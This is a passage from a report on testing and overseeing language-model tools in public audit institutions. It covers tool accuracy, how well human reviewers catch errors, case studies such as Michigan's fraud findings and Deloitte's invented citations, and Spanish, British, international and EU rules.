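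**The European Union and the United Kingdom.** The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances, devoted an issue of its journal to digital technology and AI (ECA Journal, 2026). In that issue, editor Gaston Moonen warns that language models' accuracy checks are far from error-proof and that the amount of text the models produce makes review daunting, while Jorg Petrovic, the member in charge of the Court's AI strategy, says the advantages far outweigh the drawbacks. Both are opinions about AI in general, but an institution choosing a tool would need error rates for particular tasks.

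Staff at Britain's National Audit Office use machine learning to analyse fraud risk, ready-made software for routine tests and generative AI to review board minutes. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* reports early gains in efficiency and says the office has adjusted its recruitment as productivity rises. Outside inspectors grade the office's work, but with only about seven inspections a year, their grades could reveal only a dramatic effect of these tools on audit quality.

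**ChatTCU in Brazil.** Brazil's audit court (TCU) reports the highest usage in this group. Staff have sent its general chatbot, ChatTCU, more than 4.3 million messages since 2023, with peaks of 42,000 interactions in a day. Version 7.0 adds agents that help to draft decisions, analyse appeals and check financial reports, and the court describes human review as indispensable in its announcement of that version. The court has shared the program's code with more than 160 public bodies, including audit institutions in Chile, Honduras and Mongolia.

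The announcement gives no error rate for any of these tasks, and the 4.3 million messages staff sent don't indicate how often the answers were wrong.

In its guide to earlier versions, TCU says users can check an answer about rules or case law by following its links to the passages it relies on. The links help users catch invented rulings, but they don't help when the search has missed a more recent ruling, or when a precedent is real but does not apply, like the one on sealed bids in the guard auction. Users can also rate answers, but they can report only the mistakes they notice.

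### Monitoring after a model change

ChatTCU also shows how quickly a test result can go out of date. According to TCU's guide, the court released six versions between March 2023 and May 2025, about one every five months. The first used GPT-3.5, the third GPT-4 and the fourth GPT-4 Turbo. The fifth changed the model that finds relevant passages, so answers could change even if the model that writes them stayed the same.

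Since version 6, users have been able to choose among models from several companies, rewrite the standing instructions and decide how many passages the model receives. They can also adjust the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. The court's default of zero makes answers more repeatable. Two auditors who ask ChatTCU the same question may therefore be using different models and settings, and a test of one combination may not apply to another. Other software at the court also relies on ChatTCU, so a new version could change how that software behaves.

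After a tool changes, the institution can run the old and new versions on the same locked set of closed cases. Suppose the old version is right in 270 of 300 cases and the new one in 276. The new version could have corrected 18 answers and spoiled 12 that used to be right. Auditors who had learned where the old version fails would not expect those 12 errors. The overall gain may also be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, 30 changed answers would split at least this unevenly about a third of the time.

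The locked set has the weaknesses of any archive, so the institution also needs to check live work. The cancer registry divides its 1,506 reports into twelve parts of about 126, and the specialists review one part each month. This spreads the work over the year and can reveal a sudden problem early, but the registry still needs the whole year's reports to test its two-point margin. If the model changes in June, the twelve-month total mixes results from two different tools, so the count should start again.

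Spread over twelve months, the 584 complaints in the test on signed contracts come to about 49 a month. A tool that is right 95% of the time would make two or three errors in 49 complaints. If the court investigates whenever there are six or more errors in a month, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of months. If accuracy fell to 85%, the chance of an investigation in the first month would be about three in four. If it fell to 90%, the chance would be about one in three. The court would therefore notice a badly broken update quickly but might need several months to notice a slightly worse one.

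## How well people catch the errors of a tool they review

Audit institutions that use language models generally keep an auditor responsible for the result, so the public is affected by the errors that remain after the auditor has read the tool's output. A test on closed cases can't measure how many remain, because nobody reviews the output before the testers score it.

### From the tool's errors to the errors that remain

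Suppose a tool handles 2,000 cases a year and gets 10% of them wrong, which makes 200 errors. Auditors review every output and catch 60% of the errors. They correct 120 and leave 80, so 4% of the decisions are wrong. All these numbers are invented, as are the variations below:

| Situation | Tool's errors | Errors caught | Errors added by reviewers | Errors left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewers catch 60% | 200 | 120 | 0 | 80 |
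| They also spoil 2% of correct outputs | 200 | 120 | 36 | 116 |
| They read only the cases the tool flagged | 200 | 60 | 0 | 140 |
| Better tool, but reviewers catch only 20% | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

A closed-case test estimates only the first column of numbers. The third row assumes that half of the tool's errors are irregularities it failed to flag. Reviewers who read only flagged cases will never see these errors. In the last row, the tool makes half as many errors as before, but the public gets just as many wrong decisions. That could happen if auditors check less once they learn that the tool is usually right.

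If *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that they spoil, then:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The institution also needs to know how often auditors make errors without the tool, which is hard to establish because auditors often disagree with each other. If they would get 60 of 2,000 cases (3%) wrong on their own, and 80 errors remain after they review the tool's work, then using the tool has made things worse.

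*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI-assisted payment checks in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. It assumes that the AI system flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among its flags. If reviewers read only flagged cases and correct all the real errors in them, 21 jurisdictions reach the study's target. The result is the same if the AI flags every error it could detect and reviewers stay at 80%, because the share of detectable errors corrected is the product of the two rates. If reviewers correct only 60%, the number drops to 17.

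Adding a person does not always improve on the tool's accuracy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people choosing between two possible answers with a language model's help were more accurate than the model alone. One group was right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model.

### When people follow a machine's advice

According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. An auditor makes an error of commission by signing a draft that contains an invented precedent, and an error of omission by closing a complaint because the tool missed the problem in it.

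In two Dutch experiments, however, researchers found no sign that participants deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people stereotype negatively. Whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm made no significant difference. A third experiment, with civil servants, again found no automation bias, and it did not find the effect of the teacher's ethnicity either. It took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made the officials more careful.

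*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers saw recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Such officers could reject bad advice that surprised them, but they would probably also reject surprising good advice and accept bad advice that confirmed a prejudice. An auditor who already suspects a contractor may likewise check a tool's finding less carefully if it points to wrongdoing than if it points to innocence.

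Auditors can also trust a tool too little. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two experiments in which experienced auditors from Dutch firms received AI-supported advice from specialists. In one, the researchers had some auditors first write about their strongest professional skills, to see whether this would make them more open to the advice. In an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the researchers argue that such advice threatens the professional identity of auditors who lack digital skills, who then react defensively. They also cite a survey by the software company Caseware in which 88% of auditors said that AI tools risk undermining professional judgment. A reviewer who defensively rejects correct output adds errors, as in the second row of the table.

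### Experiments with language models

Professionals often do better work with a language model than without one. *AI-Powered Lawyering* describes a randomised trial in which Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave law students six tasks. The students worked with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources; with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length; or without AI. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work.

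The number of invented items students left in their work depended on the tool. AI World (2026) reports that work done with Vincent AI contained about as many invented items as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones, though it also deepened the analysis. The same students would therefore have looked like good or bad reviewers depending on which tool they used. Productivity rose by 38% to 140% on five of the tasks, so a manager who looked only at output would not have noticed the invented items.

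Auditors also seem to benefit from AI. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* reports an experiment in which novices with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it, and experienced auditors with AI did best. But identifying more risks does not show that the auditors noticed the tool's mistakes, and the article does not report how many irrelevant risks they accepted.

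More direct evidence comes from an experiment with caseworkers, who help people apply for benefits. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, varied the accuracy of a chatbot's suggestions from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% of the questions correctly. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a summary of what appears to be the same project, reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by 40% on average, and most in the hardest cases. If that is a relative increase over 49%, caseworkers with a chatbot answered about 69% of the questions correctly and still got almost a third wrong. The project also included a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, during which use of the chatbot tended to decline.

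Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting errors in the tool's output. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the objective errors and about the same share of the omissions.

Experts who checked an AI system that rates teaching videos did somewhat better. In *EduPanel* (2026), they disagreed with 44% of the planted errors: 51% of those in which the system reported something it should not have, and 40% of those in which it missed something. They also disagreed with 10% of its correct outputs.

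If both rates held for the 2,000 cases above, reviewers would object to 88 of the 200 wrong outputs and 180 of the 1,800 correct ones, so two out of three objections would be mistaken. An institution should therefore not assume that the reviewer is right whenever a reviewer disagrees with the tool. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a check of 340 statistical claims in which an AI agent and a human audit agreed on 86%. A third check settled the rest and found that both had made errors.

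People also miss many errors in finished, well-written text when no AI is involved. The same review describes two trials of scientific peer review. In one, the 203 reviewers caught about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% did not notice that the conclusions did not follow from the results. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors out of nine.

None of these groups were government auditors, and an auditor with the full case file might do better. But this evidence suggests that the 60% catch rate in the illustration is too high. Reviewers who caught 44% of the 200 errors would miss 112, and those who caught a third would miss 133.

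### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer program to identify fraud and set penalties. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Some had come from the program alone, and in others the program had started the case and then referred it to an investigator. The state's final figures are in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

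| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A frequently quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

It is unclear whether investigators halved the error rate, because the agency does not explain how the program chose which cases to refer. If the program referred the more suspicious ones, those cases would have included more real fraud from the start.

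The figures also leave out anyone the investigators cleared, because the review covered only people who had received a penalty. Suppose the program referred 1,000 cases and 85% were false accusations, the same rate as in the findings it made alone. If investigators cleared 732 of the 850 innocent people and nobody else, they would have caught 86% of the errors, and 44% of the remaining findings would be false. But if only 44% of the referred cases were false to begin with, investigators could have caught none of the errors and the table would look the same.

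The agency said that most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had received benefits they were not owed but had not intended to commit fraud. Wrongly finding fraud is still a serious error when the finding carries a penalty. The state was refunding more than $20.8 million.

Partway through its review of the cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. For example, if someone earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven, averaging would put her wages at $600 a week and make it look as if she had worked while claiming.

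The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. An investigator who followed the agency's method would have confirmed the program's mistake, no matter how carefully they checked the sums. When the tool and the reviewer apply the same wrong rule, more review of the same kind does not catch the error. All the other reasons together account for reversals in only about 13% of the cases reviewed.

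Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. In 7.5%, the information was on file but had arrived after the original decision. A reviewer can correct mistakes like these only if the institution lets her call people and reopen cases, rather than just approve or reject what is on the screen.

### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. With the department's consent, Deloitte's team used a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse the system's code. Shortly before issuing the report, the team also used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations.

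The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist and an article by Carolyn Adams that does not appear to exist either. It also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. An academic who worked on welfare noticed the errors and told a journalist, who contacted the department seven weeks after the date on the report. The journalist's questions are in correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). One question was about the report's substance as well as its citations, because the report had used Carney's article to justify a principle of software design.

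Deloitte gave two accounts of its review. In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte (2025) wrote that staff had been trained to check AI output against source materials, and that they had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but not all. In an apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts could be true if someone read the citations without looking them up. A catch rate cannot be calculated because nobody has published how many errors the first review corrected.

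The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. A further review under the firm's chief risk officer led to a corrected version in September 2025, with changes to the footnotes, the reference lists and the summary of the court case, which had also contained errors. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. In February 2026 the department replaced that version with one that had more corrections, according to its page on the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*.

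The errors came from formatting at the end, so a test of how well the AI analysed computer code would not have revealed them. An audit institution that validates a tool for one task should expect staff to use it for others, and should check the final document as well as the tool's main output.

### Does a human reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 40 policies that prescribe such oversight and argues that they can do harm. The evidence suggests that people can't notice and correct an algorithm's errors as these policies require. Green concludes that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a controversial algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and if something goes wrong, it can blame that person instead of the algorithm or the officials who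 bought it.

Working conditions make it harder for reviewers to catch a tool's errors. Hindi (2025) quotes Green saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes a similar point about current American policy, where human review is becoming the default safeguard and policymakers assume it preserves accountability.

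There is some support for human review as one safeguard among several, because people may be better at catching a tool's errors than Green suggests. The Dutch experiments found no automation bias, and the doctors who reviewed patient messages caught some errors that would otherwise have gone out. Even a 44% catch rate reduces 200 errors to 112. But this evidence does not justify using a tool that would be unacceptable without review, which is the use Green worries about most.

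Another reply is that reviewers do more than catch errors. In Michigan, some reversals came from talking to the claimant, which the program could not do. A person accused of fraud also has reasons to want a human to listen and explain the decision. Green could accept this and still object to a policy that gives the reviewer only three minutes and no way to phone the claimant.

Green proposes stricter conditions for human oversight, though critics might worry that attacking it will encourage governments to drop it. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and the public would have to be able to review and approve the case before the agency adopted the tool. This places a demanding burden of proof on the agency, but an audit institution is unusually able to meet at least the evidence requirement, because it can put errors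 into old files and count how many its reviewers find. The legal duties of oversight are a separate matter, since a law can require a reviewer without anyone knowing how well that reviewer catches errors.

### Which ways of organising a review have evidence behind them

Judging a case before seeing the tool's answer has the best support from experiments with people. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide first reduced their over-reliance on AI. The *EduPanel* results fit this. Its experts already had their own ratings when they checked the AI's, and they revised only 21% of 312 ratings after seeing a planted error. The paper classes 17% of those revisions as misdirected, or about 11 of the 312 ratings. Experts also revised only 17% of their ratings when the AI was right, so people who have committed to an answer may ignore good advice too.

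Using AI early can work better than using it late. In a trial published in April 2026 and described by Midwest Frontier AI, about 100 law students did four tasks in sequence. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, and the other used it only as a final editor. Schwarcz, one of the researchers, was surprised that students who used AI early did better later, even without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. The trial tested legal reasoning, not the ability to find planted errors, so it doesn't contradict the research on deciding first. But it is a reason not to assume that late use of AI is always better.

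Having auditors decide before they open the tool's draft also removes most of the time saving, since they do the whole job themselves. Doing this for only a random tenth of cases would take less time. With 2,000 cases a year, that would give the institution 200 independent human answers to compare with the tool's.

There is only indirect evidence that linking each claim to its source page helps reviewers catch errors. Explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, according to the studies cited in *Trusting the Tool*, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A link to page 14 of a contract makes a date easy to check. Such links, including those in ChatTCU, are much less useful for checking whether a precedent applies or whether anything is missing.

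*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of software that checks scientific code and results, warns that tracing a result to its source establishes only that the documents agree with each other. A draft can cite an invoice accurately, with a perfect link, even if the invoice is forged. Links would have exposed the nonexistent books cited in the Deloitte report, but someone would still have had to open Carney's article to see whether it supported the point.

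Showing people both sides of a question is a promising alternative. In *Confirmation bias*, some participants saw the model's arguments for both possible answers. When the model's own guess was wrong, these participants were more accurate than those who saw no arguments. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the experiment should be repeated before an institution relies on the result. Brazil's audit court plans a feature of this kind for AssertIA, its drafting tool, and could repeat the experiment with its own auditors.

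The evidence for sampling unflagged cases comes from arithmetic and simulation. In the SNAP simulation, adding ordinary review to the review of flagged cases raised the number of jurisdictions that reached the target from 17 to 24 when reviewers corrected 60% of flagged errors, and from 21 to 27 when they corrected all of them. A small sample is more useful for estimating how many irregularities the tool missed than for correcting them. Suppose the tool leaves 1,600 of the 2,000 cases unflagged and 100 of those are irregular. A random sample of 160 would contain about ten irregular cases, and reviewers who catch 60% would find about six. The institution would learn that the tool had missed irregularities, but about 94 would remain.

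Researchers have repeatedly planted errors to measure how well reviewers catch them, but those experiments did not test whether planting errors in daily work also makes reviewers more alert. If an institution plants 50 errors and its auditors catch 30, the catch rate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. Narrowing that margin to five points takes about 370 planted errors. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before a decision goes out. It seems sensible to tell reviewers what they missed, although short training packages brought only modest improvements among 522 peer reviewers.

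Almost everyone recommends giving reviewers enough time. The clearest numbers come from an experiment on an AI reviewer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafts with one wrong figure and limited how many figures it could look up. Claude caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment used only 25 faulty drafts for each limit and, according to the paper, does not directly measure how well people catch errors. For example, a tired auditor could look up all nine figures and still overlook the wrong one.

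The experiment's assumptions suggest a way to decide how much time to spend on checking. It assumed that a lookup takes three minutes and that an error that slips through causes ten hours of trouble. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, so it saves time overall if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 ÷ 600). For 2,000 drafts, a full check would take 900 hours. If it caught every error, it would save 2,000 hours of trouble at an error rate of 10%, but only 400 at 2%. An audit court would have to choose its own values, and ten hours is far too low for an error that makes an official repay money she does not owe.

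## Rules for validation, human review and responsibility

Official rules on language models in auditing usually require a person to review the output and take responsibility for it. An inspector can easily confirm that someone signed off a review, but needs test results to know whether that person would have caught a mistake. The rules require such results less often, and where they require a test of the tool itself, they let the institution set the pass mark.

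### The Spanish guide of July 2026

Many of Spain's regions have their own audit bodies, separate from the national Court of Audit. On 1 July 2026 the presidents of these bodies approved *Utilización de la IA Generativa en las fiscalizaciones* (GPF-OCEX 5371, 2026), a guide from their association, ASOCEX, to using generative AI in audits. Each body can adapt the guide to its own rules.

Under the guide, the audit team bears full and exclusive responsibility for the results of an audit, with or without AI. Auditors may use only authorised tools and may not connect them to the audited body's systems. They must label any AI-written text in a report and may not use AI to write conclusions. A Spanish auditor could therefore use a system like INACIA to extract facts and list allegations, but not to draft the proposed ruling, which is the part its developers scored.

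ASOCEX treats a tool's output as indicative evidence, which can't support a conclusion without other evidence. If the tool marks an unusual payment as high risk, the auditor still has to examine the documents before reporting an irregularity. The same caution applies when the tool finds nothing. In one example from ASOCEX's guide, a tool reads files on staff pay and raises no alert, and the auditor wrongly concludes that salary supplements carry no significant risk. The data may have been poor, or the tool may be unable to detect that kind of problem.

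An inspector can check the rule on alerts by looking for the document behind each irregularity in a report. The rule on silence is harder to check because the only sign of a breach is missing work, so the inspector would have to compare the tests in the approved work programme with those the team carried out. The guide makes this possible by requiring teams to record every change to the programme, with its date and reasons, and any test they could not perform.

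A tool can also lose a warning that it has already found. ASOCEX describes a pay file in which some supplements lack a clear justification. One module extracts the data, another summarises it and a third rates the whole file. Along the way, the modules reduce the missing justification to a formality and then drop it from the summary. The tool then reports that the spending is properly supported, even though no module invented anything. Someone has to save the output of every module to find out where the warning disappeared.

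### A validation report without right answers

The guide lists six questions for validating a prompt, the written instruction to the model. They cover whether the prompt gives the model a role, states the purpose of the test, names the risk, identifies the data, sets thresholds for exceptions and asks for a record of the steps. If all six answers are yes, the prompt's structure is adequate. An auditor can answer the questions without running the prompt, so a prompt that passes can still produce wrong results.

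An annex shows what a "validation report" on a completed test should contain. The example is titled "Validation_Contract_Analysis_Q1_2026" (translated), and its test is to verify that there was no bias in supplier selection. The other fields record the audit area, the work programme, the date and time, the model and version, the name of the output file and the prompts in order.

If a team ran this test on 400 contracts, the report would record what the team asked, when, and of which model, which would help others repeat the work. But it has no field for the correct answer for each contract or the number of errors. A tool that judged 95% of the contracts correctly and one that judged half of them correctly could produce equally complete reports. The example also conflicts with the guide's rule on silence, because a tool that flags no biased awards has not verified that there were none.

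The tool writes this report itself at the end of the session, when the auditor asks it for the exact time, its model and version, and the prompts. A language model doesn't reliably know the time or its own version unless the surrounding software supplies them, and it may give a plausible guess instead. ASOCEX tells auditors to discard any report with gaps or errors and request another. An auditor could then keep requesting reports until one looks right, and discard what might be the only sign that something was wrong. The guide also calls for system logs, which record the same details automatically. The logs are a better record, and auditors should keep any faulty report on file with its replacement.

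### Corroborating the output

Another annex lists eleven ways to corroborate a result, such as recalculating figures, repeating the test independently, inspecting documents and asking third parties for confirmation. The following example uses invented numbers to show how some of them might work on the 400 contracts.

The auditors first compare the tool's input with the contract register, which lists 412 contracts, and find that the tool received only 400. The tool flagged 30 of the 400, and the auditors inspect the documents and confirm a problem in 21. They also repeat the test by hand on a random 74 of the 370 unflagged contracts and find four problems, which suggests about 20 among all 370. The tool's precision is therefore 70%, and its recall is about 51% (21 out of an estimated 41). The recall figure is rough because four problems in the sample are compatible with about 7 to 45 among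 all the unflagged contracts.

ASOCEX recommends sampling the tool's results, especially where the assessed risk is highest. A busy team might take that to mean the flagged contracts and skip the unflagged ones. The team would then learn that the tool's precision is 70%, but not that the tool misses about half of the problems.

The guide rejects using a second generative AI tool to corroborate the first, because both may have the same biases. It also suggests cross-checks between different AI systems to find errors. These positions are compatible if auditors use a second model only to flag possible errors and resolve them by other means.

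None of the eleven procedures checks AI output against closed cases. Most compare it with evidence from the current audit, which avoids leakage but gives results for only that audit. An institution could use closed cases in the technical validation procedure, which calls for a test plan, metrics and borderline cases. They would also suit "certification by use case", the guide's term for formally evaluating a tool in specific uses before deployment. The guide sets no sample size or pass mark for either. Teams could at least record confirmed flags, false alarms and misses found by sampling in a common format, so that after a year the institution would have error rates for each task.

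### How many errors a certified tool may make

The Spanish guide's section on risks is based on the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which the British audit regulator wrote for private firms. The FRC discusses certification in more detail. A firm certifies a tool for one use at a time and tests it on ordinary, borderline and diverse cases, and on cases that target known weaknesses. It may certify the tool again after an update, a change of use or a run of poor results.

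The FRC leaves the tolerable number of errors to professional judgment and links it to how people review the tool's output. In one of its examples, a tool summarises board minutes and the auditor must also read the minutes, so the firm can accept more errors. In another, a tool scores sales contracts for risk, and auditors test those above a threshold. Nobody checks every score, so the FRC treats performance in testing as a good proxy for performance in use. This is reasonable only if the test contracts resemble the real ones. The cancer registry's first test reports did not resemble real reports.

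It makes sense to base the tolerance for a tool's errors on how many of them reviewers catch, but overestimating that share can let too many errors through. Suppose an institution accepts that 5% of results will be wrong after review. If it believes that reviewers catch 80% of the tool's errors, it can certify a tool that is wrong 25% of the time. If they actually catch 40%, then 15% of results will be wrong after review. The institution should therefore measure the catch rate before it sets the tolerance.

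Firms may also release a tool to a few teams before full certification. The FRC notes that these teams often carry out the usual procedure in full alongside the tool. This resembles a silent trial, except that the auditors can see the tool's output, so their own answers are not independent of it.

### International standards

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that many public audit bodies adapt. At its June 2026 meeting, the board discussed a roadmap for guides on managing the quality of AI tools (IAASB, 2026). The Spanish guide takes three characteristics of these tools from the roadmap: opacity, answers that vary between runs, and behaviour that changes after updates. Opacity, for example, can affect how much people need to review and document.

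IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* began on 11 November 2026 with an introduction and a first guide on basic concepts. The guide that matters most for testing covers quality management before deployment and is due in January or February 2027, according to IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*. Guides on use and on later monitoring should follow by August. None of the guides will add new requirements. IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Workstream* explains that the board started from the working hypothesis that its existing quality standards, with some extra support, could be enough.

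INTOSAI's standards for public auditing apply whatever tool the auditor uses. Its fundamental principles (ISSAI 100) require a file that lets an experienced auditor with no prior knowledge of the audit understand the work, the evidence and the reasoning behind important judgments. An institution can check this by giving the file to an auditor from another unit, without access to the tool, and asking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. That auditor does not need to know how the model works, because the evidence has to support the conclusion without it.

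### The Brazilian court's own guide

Brazil's audit court (TCU) has issued an undated staff guide, *Guia de uso de inteligência artificial generativa*. Under the guide, staff remain fully responsible for the documents they write and must review whatever the AI produced. New AI systems need the agreement of the relevant department and the IT unit, and final approval from the court's IT management committee. The guide does not require a performance test for approval.

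Most guidelines in the guide begin with words such as "it is recommended" or "it is suggested", yet staff who do not follow it may face disciplinary measures. This leaves some doubt about which guidelines are binding.

One sensible rule is to avoid using generative AI for content that the user could not validate, but this relies on people to judge their own ability to find mistakes. TCU could check that judgment by giving auditors drafts with planted errors and comparing how many errors they expect to find with how many they find.

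### Could the EU AI Act cover an audit court's tool?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the institution using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

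An inspector can test a stop button and look up training records. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a system can have every feature in Article 14 while its reviewers still miss most of its mistakes.

These duties apply only if the system is high-risk. Annex III lists as high-risk those systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to specific facts. A tool that helps the judges of an audit court decide whether an official must repay a loss fits this description closely. But the Act does not define "judicial authority", and audit courts also do much work that is not judicial.

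In a 2012 case on a different question (C-363/11), the EU's Court of Justice declined to answer questions from Greece's Court of Audit because the Greek court was checking a payment before it was made, which the Court of Justice did not regard as a judicial function. If judges read the AI Act in the same way, whether a tool is covered will depend on the task it is used for rather than the institution's name. A tool for liability cases at Italy's Court of Auditors, which has constitutional jurisdiction over public accounts, would then probably be covered, while one for its performance audits would not. Spain's regional bodies do not judge officials' liability, so most of their tools would not be covered. But the national Court of Audit can delegate investigations for liability cases to them, and a tool for that work would be borderline.

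Article 6 exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk and do not materially influence the decision. These include systems for narrow procedural tasks, for preparatory work, and for finding departures from earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment. A system that extracts the value of a contract would probably qualify, but one that drafts the proposed ruling probably would not, because its purpose is to influence the decision. The exemption never covers a system that profiles individuals, and a provider that relies on it must document why.

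The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The Act does not cover testing before a system enters service, so an institution can run a tool on its archive without waiting for these dates. Data protection law still applies. A silent trial may count as testing in real-world conditions, for which the Act has separate rules.

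### Reasons, reply and what to keep on file

A decision has to state the facts, the rule and how the rule applies to them. "The system rated this contract as high risk" is not enough, because the audited body cannot dispute it. ASOCEX's *Guía de auditoría de procesos de gestión que integran Inteligencia Artificial Generativa* (2026), which is about auditing other bodies' AI, notes that an auditor cannot verify that a tool followed the legal criteria if nobody can trace how it reached a result. If two equally deserving applicants for a grant receive different scores, the scoring may have breached the principle of equal treatment. An audit institution that criticises others on these grounds should expect the same questions about its own tools.

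The audited body also needs a chance to reply. INTOSAI's standard for performance audits (ISSAI 3000) requires auditors to invite comments before publishing the report and to record why they accepted or rejected them. If a tool's summary of the reply leaves out an argument, an auditor who reads only the summary will miss it. TCU annulled the guard auction because an official had decided without reading a bidder's counter-arguments. An audit court that relied on an incomplete summary could make the same mistake.

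Where a high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For anyone to contest a decision properly, the institution needs to keep:

- the papers the tool read, and a list of any that failed to load
- the prompts, model version, settings and time of each run
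- the legal passages the tool retrieved, and the date of the database
- the output before anyone edited it, including the flags that the auditor rejected
- the reviewer's name, changes and reasons
- the evidence that supports the finding without the tool

The unedited output matters because running the tool again may produce a different answer, or the supplier may have withdrawn the model. The output may also help the accused. If the auditor rejected the tool's proposal to clear an official, the official will want to know why, but her right to see the documents submitted to the judges may not cover a draft that the auditors kept.

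The AI Act requires institutions to keep the logs of a high-risk system for at least six months, which is too short for many appeals. In February 2026, for example, Brazil's roads department lost its appeal against a ruling from 2024. Institutions should keep the logs at least until the time for any appeal has run out.

### Who answers for an error

Professional rules place responsibility on the person who signs. The *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026) from CCAB, a group of British and Irish accountancy bodies, is typical in stating that AI does not diminish an accountant's personal responsibility. Financial liability is a separate matter. Brazilian law makes public officials personally liable for their decisions and technical opinions in cases of intent or gross error. Signing a draft that cites an invented ruling might count as gross error if opening one link would have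 exposed it, but missing a subtle omission in a long file probably would not.

Someone harmed by a public decision usually claims against the institution. In Spain, the administration pays and then recovers the money from an official who acted with intent or gross negligence. This is fair in principle, because the institution chose the tool and decided how much time the auditors would have. The Spanish guide fits this principle less well, because it gives the audit team "full and exclusive" responsibility. That phrase may mean only that nobody can blame the machine, but an institution could also use it to blame an auditor for a tool the institution should never have authorised.

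The supplier's responsibility depends mostly on the contract. TCU warns that contractors who break the rules in its guide may be in breach of contract, but this is separate from responsibility for a tool's wrong answers. To cover those, a contract would limit the error rate on an agreed test and require notice of model changes. The new EU product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. An official who wrongly had to repay money could not claim for that loss under the directive.

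Under the AI Act, a public body that develops a high-risk system and puts it into service under its own name has the duties of both provider and user. This would apply to an EU audit court that built its own drafting tool for judges.

The records help to show who could have prevented an error:

| Error | Who could have prevented it | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| The draft cites a ruling that does not exist | The auditor, by opening the ruling | Reviewer's notes |
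| The tool applies a repealed law | The institution, by updating the database | Database date |
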